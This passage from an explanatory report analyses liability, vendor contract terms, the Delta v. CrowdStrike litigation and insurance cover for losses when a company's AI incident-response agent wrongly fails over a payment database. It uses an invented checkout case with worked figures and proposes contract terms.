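| Negligence | Whoever could have taken a reasonable precaution | Which precaution was missing, mostly from other firms' records | Nobody, if everyone was careful |
| Strict liability for the deploying company | The company, including when it decides how often the agent may act | That the agent's action caused the loss | The company, if it stays solvent |
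| Strict liability for the vendor | The vendor, which can fix shared defects but not a customer's choice of limits | That the product was defective and caused the loss | A large vendor can, but a start-up may not be able to |
| Agency-based liability | The company, as if an engineer had acted | That a careful engineer would have acted differently | The company, if it stays solvent |

For an agent like the one at checkout, agency-based liability for the deploying company seems the best of these rules. It gives merchants one obvious defendant, which holds most of the records and chose the agent's scope. The company would be liable for a careless failover whether a person or an agent performed it, so the rule also gives it less reason to prefer one over the other. If the product was at fault, the company could then try to get the vendor to reimburse its payments to merchants.

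A liability rule helps the furniture shop only if the company can pay. The company could easily pay one claim for $15,000, but if the same failover cost 2,000 merchants that much, it would owe $30 million, and a merchant that won its case might still recover only a fraction of its loss.

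## How contracts and insurance divide the loss

A payments company that has to compensate merchants after its agent's mistake can try to pass some of the cost to a supplier or an insurer. The agent vendor's contract probably contains a liability cap, which limits how much the company can recover from the vendor. The company's insurers may exclude AI altogether or cover only certain kinds of failure. In the invented checkout case, these terms determine how much of the $400,000 loss from a wrong database failover the company bears.

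### What standard terms leave with the customer

AWS is both a cloud provider and an agent vendor. Under the *Customer Agreement* in force in 2025, AWS's customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. AWS's terms for AI services add that customers are responsible for what they do, or fail to do, when using those services. An agent that repairs a customer's system works inside the customer's account, so the customer is responsible by default for a wrong failover.

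The model developer Anthropic has similar terms, but most companies that buy an agent from another vendor have no contract with the model's developer. The table compares the two firms' standard terms from 2025. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

| Term | AWS, *Customer Agreement* and AI terms | Anthropic, *Commercial Terms of Service* |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for actions | The customer's, for all activity under its account | The customer must judge whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it |
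| Warranty | None that the service will be free of errors or interruptions | None that the service will be free of errors or interruptions |
| Excluded losses | Lost profits, revenue, customers and data, and other indirect losses | Much the same |
| Liability cap | What the customer paid for the service at fault in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Main protection for customers against outsiders' claims | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property | The same |

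AWS's liability cap depends on which service was at fault. Suppose the checkout company pays AWS $1.2 million a year, including $60,000 for the agent. If the agent chose the wrong moment for a failover, AWS would owe at most $60,000. It could owe less, because the exclusions apply before the cap. If a court found that the only direct loss was $30,000 of engineers' repair work, AWS would owe $30,000.

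An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. The indemnities that suppliers usually offer cover intellectual property claims, not a furniture shop's lost sales. AWS's agreement also requires the customer to indemnify AWS against third parties' claims about the customer's use of the service. If the furniture shop sued AWS over the failover, AWS could try to recover the cost from its customer, the payments company.

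Contracts can divide responsibility more finely than this. Edge Delta's *MSA Terms* (2025), a monitoring software company's standard terms, give the customer control over which data the service receives, because the customer configures the connections. This is reasonable for data but would be less so for an agent's actions. The customer can choose which database the agent may access but can't control how the model interprets a chart.

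Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a liability cap. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a supplier that relies on its own standard terms to show that a cap is reasonable, although the Act exempts many international contracts. A customer that could have negotiated the terms or bought insurance has a weaker argument that the cap was unreasonable.

### Credits for downtime

Cloud providers promise a level of availability and give customers service credits, or discounts on their bills, when they miss it. AWS gives a 10% credit on an RDS database run across two sites for any month in which availability falls below 99.95%. A 25-minute outage in a 30-day month lowers availability to about 99.94%. If the checkout company pays $8,000 a month for the database, it gets an $800 credit for an outage that costs it $12,500.

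The customer is unlikely to get even that credit if the agent caused the outage. AWS gives no credit for downtime that results from the customer's own actions, and an agent using a role the customer created looks to AWS like the customer. This result is odd when AWS supplies both the database and the agent, so a customer in that position should ask for a clause that makes AWS responsible for downtime the agent causes. The credit also depends on the database being unavailable, so the customer gets none if the agent rolls back the wrong checkout release and payments fail while the database keeps running.

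### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A lawsuit over a CrowdStrike software update may show how well a vendor's liability cap holds when the vendor changes a customer's live systems without asking, although no AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, remotely updates its Falcon security software on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, it released a faulty configuration update that crashed more than eight million Windows devices.

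Delta Air Lines was the worst-affected American airline. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting about 1.3 million customers. Delta put its out-of-pocket losses at over $500 million and also sought damages for lost future revenue and harm to its reputation.

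Delta and CrowdStrike signed a contract in June 2022 that capped liability and excluded indirect and consequential losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer puts the cap in the "single-digit millions", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claims.

Delta therefore needs a claim that isn't subject to the cap. In its complaint, Delta Air Lines (2024) accused CrowdStrike of breach of contract, but also of gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud, supplying a defective product and deceptive business practices, and asked for punitive damages. In a letter to Delta's lawyers that August, CrowdStrike (2024) had already denied the central accusation of gross negligence, as well as wilful misconduct, while repeating its apology. ASIS International reported that CrowdStrike then brought its own case, asking a federal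 court to declare that it owed Delta only what the contract provided.

Lawyers told TechTarget that Delta could avoid the cap by proving gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which they described as recklessness by someone who knew that severe damage might follow. Georgia's statute defines gross negligence somewhat differently, as failing to take even the slight care that a careless person would take. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without proper testing and sent it to all customers at once, when it could have tried it on a few first.

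On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike proceed. She noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike therefore entered its computers without permission.

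Delta had already withdrawn its claims about a defective product and deceptive practices. The judge also rejected the fraud claim for anything CrowdStrike said before the June 2022 contract. CRN reported that the whole fraud claim was dismissed, but Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that a narrower version survived. Reuters' account is more plausible because the date in the ruling leaves room for a claim about later statements.

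Ellerbe was also not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule, which in this setting keeps contractual losses out of tort claims. She reasoned that two sophisticated businesses could have agreed to set the rule aside. But she was deciding which claims could continue, not what CrowdStrike would owe if Delta proved them, and Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at that early stage only if they are certain it can't succeed. Transportation Today reads too much into the ruling when it infers that any damages will probably stay within the cap.

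CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026 that it and Delta were still exchanging evidence in the case. A federal judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026. The same judge had dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, ruling that federal airline law overrode their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. An appeal court upheld that ruling in May 2026, and in September one passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*.

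The incident has still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million from July 2024 to April 2026, after deducting expected insurance payments, according to its accounts, including the annual figures in *Commitments and Contingencies*. But CrowdStrike described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurers are covering all of them.

Delta's own conduct may reduce any damages it recovers. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta needed five. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems and say the airline refused their help. A company whose agent deletes a database would face the same argument if, like PocketOS, it had no recent backup of its own.

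### What the case implies for an agent's unapproved change

Suppose the checkout company chose review mode, and a fault in the vendor's software caused the agent to fail over the database without asking. This resembles Delta's allegation about automatic updates, since in both cases the customer had refused permission and the vendor's system acted anyway. But Ellerbe let the trespass claim proceed because Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike acted knowingly. If nobody at the vendor knew that the agent could skip the approval step, the company probably has an ordinary breach-of-contract claim, subject to the cap. Its case would be much stronger if other customers had been reporting the fault for months.

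If the company had chosen autonomous mode and put failovers on the agent's list of permitted actions, it would struggle to argue that the failover was unauthorised. A wrong diagnosis wouldn't normally be gross negligence either, because every agent makes some mistakes and both parties knew that when they signed. The cap would therefore very likely still apply.

A vendor takes a greater risk when it replaces the underlying model for every customer overnight without testing it on live repairs. This is closest to what Delta says CrowdStrike did. Releasing the new model to a few customers first would limit any damage and give the vendor evidence that it had taken care.

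Suing for gross negligence is rarely practical, though, for a loss as small as the checkout company's. Eighteen months after Delta sued, the parties were still exchanging evidence. A company trying to recover the $340,000 above a $60,000 cap could spend more than that on lawyers and experts, so it should negotiate better terms before it turns the agent on.

### Four ways to divide the loss

Standard contract terms put nearly all the loss on the deploying company. This makes some sense because the company sets the agent's limits and can buy insurance, and it keeps the agent's price down. But it also gives the vendor little reason to fix faults that affect all its customers.

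Suppose a vendor has 50 customers, and each suffers one wrong failover a year at a cost of $400,000, or $20 million in total. An improvement costing $2 million a year would halve the number of mistakes and save customers $10 million. If the vendor is liable for every mistake but only up to $60,000 each time, the improvement would cut its annual liability from $3 million to $1.5 million. That saving is less than the improvement costs, so liability alone gives the vendor no reason to make the change. Fear of losing customers might, but CRN reports that the outage seemed to have little effect on CrowdStrike's business, and Delta was still using Falcon when the judge ruled.

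A second scheme divides losses by control, so each party pays for failures in what it configured. The company pays if its platform team enters the wrong limit, and the vendor pays if the failure comes from its change to the model or a default setting. This fits Calabresi's idea of charging whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. However, many failures have more than one cause. The checkout agent might roll back a harmless release partly because the company's runbook lists releases as the first thing to check and partly because the model misread the evidence. The contract needs a simple rule for these cases, such as an equal split, to avoid costly disputes over each party's share.

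The parties could also agree on a higher cap for autonomous mode, because the vendor can no longer rely on a person to catch its mistakes. The price of that higher cap would be informative. Suppose the vendor raises the cap on a wrong failover from $60,000 to $300,000, and the agent performs 24 failovers a year. If it gets 1% of them wrong, the extra liability costs the vendor an average of:

24 × 0.01 × $240,000 = $57,600 a year

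At 2.8%, where failovers only just break even for the company, the figure is about $161,000. A vendor that advertises high accuracy but asks $200,000 a year for the higher cap presumably expects more mistakes than it admits, or doesn't know how many to expect.

Under an outcome guarantee, the vendor pays if the service fails to deliver a stated result, and the customer doesn't have to prove the vendor was careless. Security companies already offer similar guarantees. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty* (2021) covers certain expenses, up to a cap, if a customer of its managed service suffers a breach. It excludes incidents that had already begun, and apart from the warranty, the service is provided "as is". CrowdStrike has insured itself against these payments and reports no material costs from its warranties and indemnities so far. That may be because the service works well or because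 the conditions for payment are hard to meet.

A guarantee for an incident-response agent would have to define success carefully. If the vendor promises only that the alert will clear within five minutes, it can earn the fee with an agent that keeps restarting programs without fixing anything. For a payment system, the share of payments succeeding an hour later is a better measure. The vendor will also prefer to guarantee only the easy incidents, which is acceptable if the price reflects it.

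### Terms for the checkout agent

The best contract for the checkout company makes each party pay for losses from what it controls, and raises the cap on the vendor's liability when the agent exceeds its permission. The company then pays for losses from choices only it can make, and the vendor has a strong reason to enforce the limits it sells. The draft below is invented, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law.

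| Term | Invented wording | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The company answers for actions that the signed authorisation allows. The vendor answers for any action outside it, and for any action in review mode without a recorded approval. | The company writes narrow permissions, and the vendor makes them hold |
| Shared causes | If both parties' faults contributed, each pays half of the loss, up to its cap. | Both fix their own faults instead of arguing about shares |
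| Ordinary cap | The greater of $60,000 and 12 months' fees. | Keeps the price down for actions that do little harm |
| Higher cap | $400,000 for actions that are the vendor's responsibility under the first term. | The vendor tests the approval step and the limits before each release |
| Recoverable losses | Repair work, rebuilding payment records and sums owed to merchants count as direct losses. | Stops the exclusions from emptying the cap |
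| Changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model or default, and keeps the old version available meanwhile. It pays for losses from a change it didn't announce. | Gives the company time to retest and sign again |
| Records | The vendor keeps complete logs for two years and hands them over within five days of an incident. If it can't, the parties presume that its product was at fault. | The vendor preserves the evidence |
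| Downtime | Downtime that the agent causes through the vendor's fault counts towards service credits. | A firm that sells both the agent and the cloud service can't treat its agent as the customer |
| Limiting the loss | The company keeps a tested backup outside the vendor's control and somebody on call. | The company doesn't rely on compensation in place of preparation |

The vendor will resist the higher cap most. A start-up with 50 customers could owe $20 million if a bad release made its agent exceed its permissions at all of them at once, and it might go bankrupt before paying. The company could accept a lower cap in return for proof that the vendor has insurance without an AI exclusion. It might also have more success asking for the change notices and the logs, which cost the vendor little and help the company whatever the cap is.

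The payments company can also cap its own liability to merchants, but that only moves the loss to the furniture shop, which knows the least about the agent and had no say in its permissions.

### Which policy might cover a wrong failover

A company usually has several insurance policies, each for a different type of loss.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Difficulty with a wrong failover |
|---|---|---|
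| General liability | Injury to people and damage to physical property | Lost sales and deleted records are neither |
| Errors and omissions | Customers' claims over mistakes in a professional service | The customer must allege that the company did something wrong |
| Cyber | Attacks on the company's systems and, in some policies, accidental failures | The agent had permission to be there |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | Doesn't repay merchants |

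General liability has received the most attention because of new exclusions from ISO, the unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for American insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ISO endorsements that exclude injury, property damage and some other harms arising out of generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code, a definition that easily covers an incident-response agent built on a language model.

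For the checkout company, though, the exclusion changes little. ISO's standard general liability form already doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so the policy would rarely have paid for a lost payment record. The exclusion matters more to a company whose agent controls heating or machinery, where a mistake can flood a house or injure someone.

Exclusions in other policies could hurt the checkout company much more. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims connected with any actual or alleged use of AI. It was written for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. The company would expect to rely on its errors and omissions policy to defend itself against the furniture shop, so an absolute exclusion in that policy could leave it with no cover at all.

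An exclusion's wording on causation matters as much as its definition of AI. Stewarts warn policyholders about broad wording that lets an insurer refuse a claim if AI played any part in the loss, even when the policy covers the main cause. Suppose a power failure takes down the payment database, and the agent then sends the engineer a mistaken diagnosis that delays her by five minutes. Under a broad exclusion, the insurer could try to refuse the whole claim. The company should ask for wording that excludes only losses caused mainly by the AI, or only the extra loss the AI caused.

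### An authorised agent is not an intruder

Insurers designed cyber policies mainly for attacks. A typical policy pays after unauthorised access, malicious code or an attempt to flood a system with traffic. If an outsider's AI agent breaks into the checkout company, Stewarts see no reason why the policy shouldn't apply, because the definitions of these events don't depend on whether the attacker is human. But nobody breaks in when the company's own agent performs a failover with credentials the company gave it.

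Some insurers have added "affirmative" AI cover, meaning wording that expressly includes AI. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition extended its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI. That removes doubt about attacks that use AI, but it doesn't clearly help here, because the payment database's security worked as intended and let in an agent with valid permission.

The company therefore needs cover for "system failure", which usually means an unplanned and unintentional outage without an attack. Whether an agent's failover qualifies depends on whether the policy requires the action itself to be unintentional or only the outage, since the database switch was deliberate but stopping payments was not. The same question arises when an engineer enters a mistaken command, and some policies resolve it by expressly including human operators' errors. The company should ask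 its insurer to add errors by authorised automated systems to the policy's definition of system failure.

Insurers also exclude deliberate wrongdoing. There is no settled rule yet on whether an agent's conduct counts as the company's intentional wrongdoing. Stewarts argue that a company should start from the position that it doesn't, since intent is a human state of mind. Attention would then shift to the people who instructed and supervised the agent. A signed authorisation with sensible limits would help the company show that nobody intended the harm.

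Even when a cyber policy applies, it commonly pays for lost income only after a waiting period, often around eight hours. It would therefore not cover lost income from the engineer's 25-minute outage or from one lasting from 03:10 to 08:00. Most of the $400,000 would have to qualify instead as the cost of restoring records or as a liability to merchants.

It is also unclear whether insurance covers payments that the company makes to keep merchants loyal. After a 2016 computer failure disrupted about 475,000 Southwest Airlines customers, the insurer Liberty argued that the airline's covered losses didn't reach the $50 million at which Liberty's policy began. A Texas federal court read the policy's "but for" test broadly and sided with Southwest in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*. On that reading, a month of free service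 for affected merchants might count as a loss if the company would not have offered it without the outage.

When an agent makes several mistakes in one night, the payout can depend on whether the insurer counts them as one event or several, a question called aggregation. Suppose a bad model update makes the agent take ten wrong actions that cost $80,000 each. The company's policy has a retention of $100,000, which is the part of each loss the company bears itself, and a sublimit of $500,000, which is the most the insurer pays for this type of loss. If the insurer counts ten events, each loss falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If it counts one event, the loss is $800,000 and the insurer pays $500,000.

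### Specialist cover and its conditions

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has insured AI vendors' performance promises since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This cover suits an incident-response agent better than a cyber policy does, because a claim doesn't depend on finding an attacker. But the initial assessment has to reflect real incidents. If the insurer tests the agent on familiar faults, it may set the expected performance too high, and the insurer and policyholder will then disagree about whether the agent got worse or the incidents got harder.

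Insurers may also want to control the agent. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the risk that remains. An insurer with that power would have good reason to prevent mistakes but less reason to prevent delays. If it pays for wrong failovers but not for an outage that lasts an extra 23 minutes, it gains by blocking any doubtful action, including many that would have helped. The company should keep the right to decide what the agent may do, or make the insurer share the cost of delays it causes.

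Before selling cover, insurers ask how the company supervises its AI. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, reports that underwriters now request documents such as protocols for human involvement. An insurer may treat a statement in the company's application as a warranty and refuse a claim if the statement was untrue.

This is a danger with agents whose settings change. Suppose the checkout company tells its insurer that a person approves every change to production. If an engineer later leaves a new incident response plan on its default autonomous setting, the insurer has grounds to argue that the company misdescribed its controls. It would be safer for the company to attach the signed authorisation to its application and tell the insurer whenever the scope widens.

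Errors and omissions policies generally cover claims that arrive during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. If the agent corrupts payment records in November and a merchant complains in February, the policy in force in February applies. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the January renewal, the company could have no cover for what the agent did in November. The company should report any serious incident to its insurer at once, since many policies let it register a possible claim before anyone has made one.

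### Working through the $400,000

The figures below assume that the whole loss is of a kind the policy covers, which is optimistic given the waiting period and the exclusions. The vendor's cap is $60,000, the retention is $100,000 and the sublimit is $500,000.

| What happens | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor isn't liable and the insurer refuses the claim | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
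| The vendor is liable and the insurer refuses the claim | $60,000 | $0 | $340,000 |
| The vendor is liable and the insurer accepts the claim | $60,000 | $240,000 | $100,000 |
| The vendor isn't liable and the insurer accepts the claim | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

In the third row, the vendor's payment reduces the loss to $340,000, the company bears the first $100,000 of that, and the insurer pays the rest. The sublimit doesn't affect a loss of this size. If the sublimit were $150,000, the company would bear $190,000.

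When the insurer accepts the claim, the company bears $100,000 whether or not the vendor pays, because the vendor's $60,000 reduces the insurer's loss. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, so the cap the company agreed to matters to the insurer too. Some policies restrict a company's freedom to give up rights to recover from others.

This result depends on the order in which the policy counts payments. If the company could count the vendor's $60,000 towards its own retention, the insurer would pay $300,000 and the company would bear only $40,000. Insurers contest how payments from third parties affect what they owe. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer has refused to pay for losses from the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline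 in full.

The company may not know in advance which row applies. If the vendor is liable and the insurer has a 50% chance of accepting the claim, the company bears $220,000 on average. If a clearer definition of "system failure" made acceptance certain, the company would save an average of $120,000 per wrong failover, twice the vendor's cap.

Insurance also affects how much freedom the company gives the agent. When a mistake costs $400,000, a failover at night is worth attempting only if the agent is right at least 97.2% of the time. If the company expects to bear only $100,000, the threshold drops to:

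100,000 / (100,000 + 11,500) ≈ 89.7%

A company that used the lower figure would let a much less reliable agent fail over its database, and the vendor and insurer would pay for most of the extra mistakes. At the next renewal, the insurer would probably raise the premium, increase the retention or add an exclusion. The service owner should therefore use the full $400,000 when deciding what the agent may do, and add any losses that merchants can't recover.
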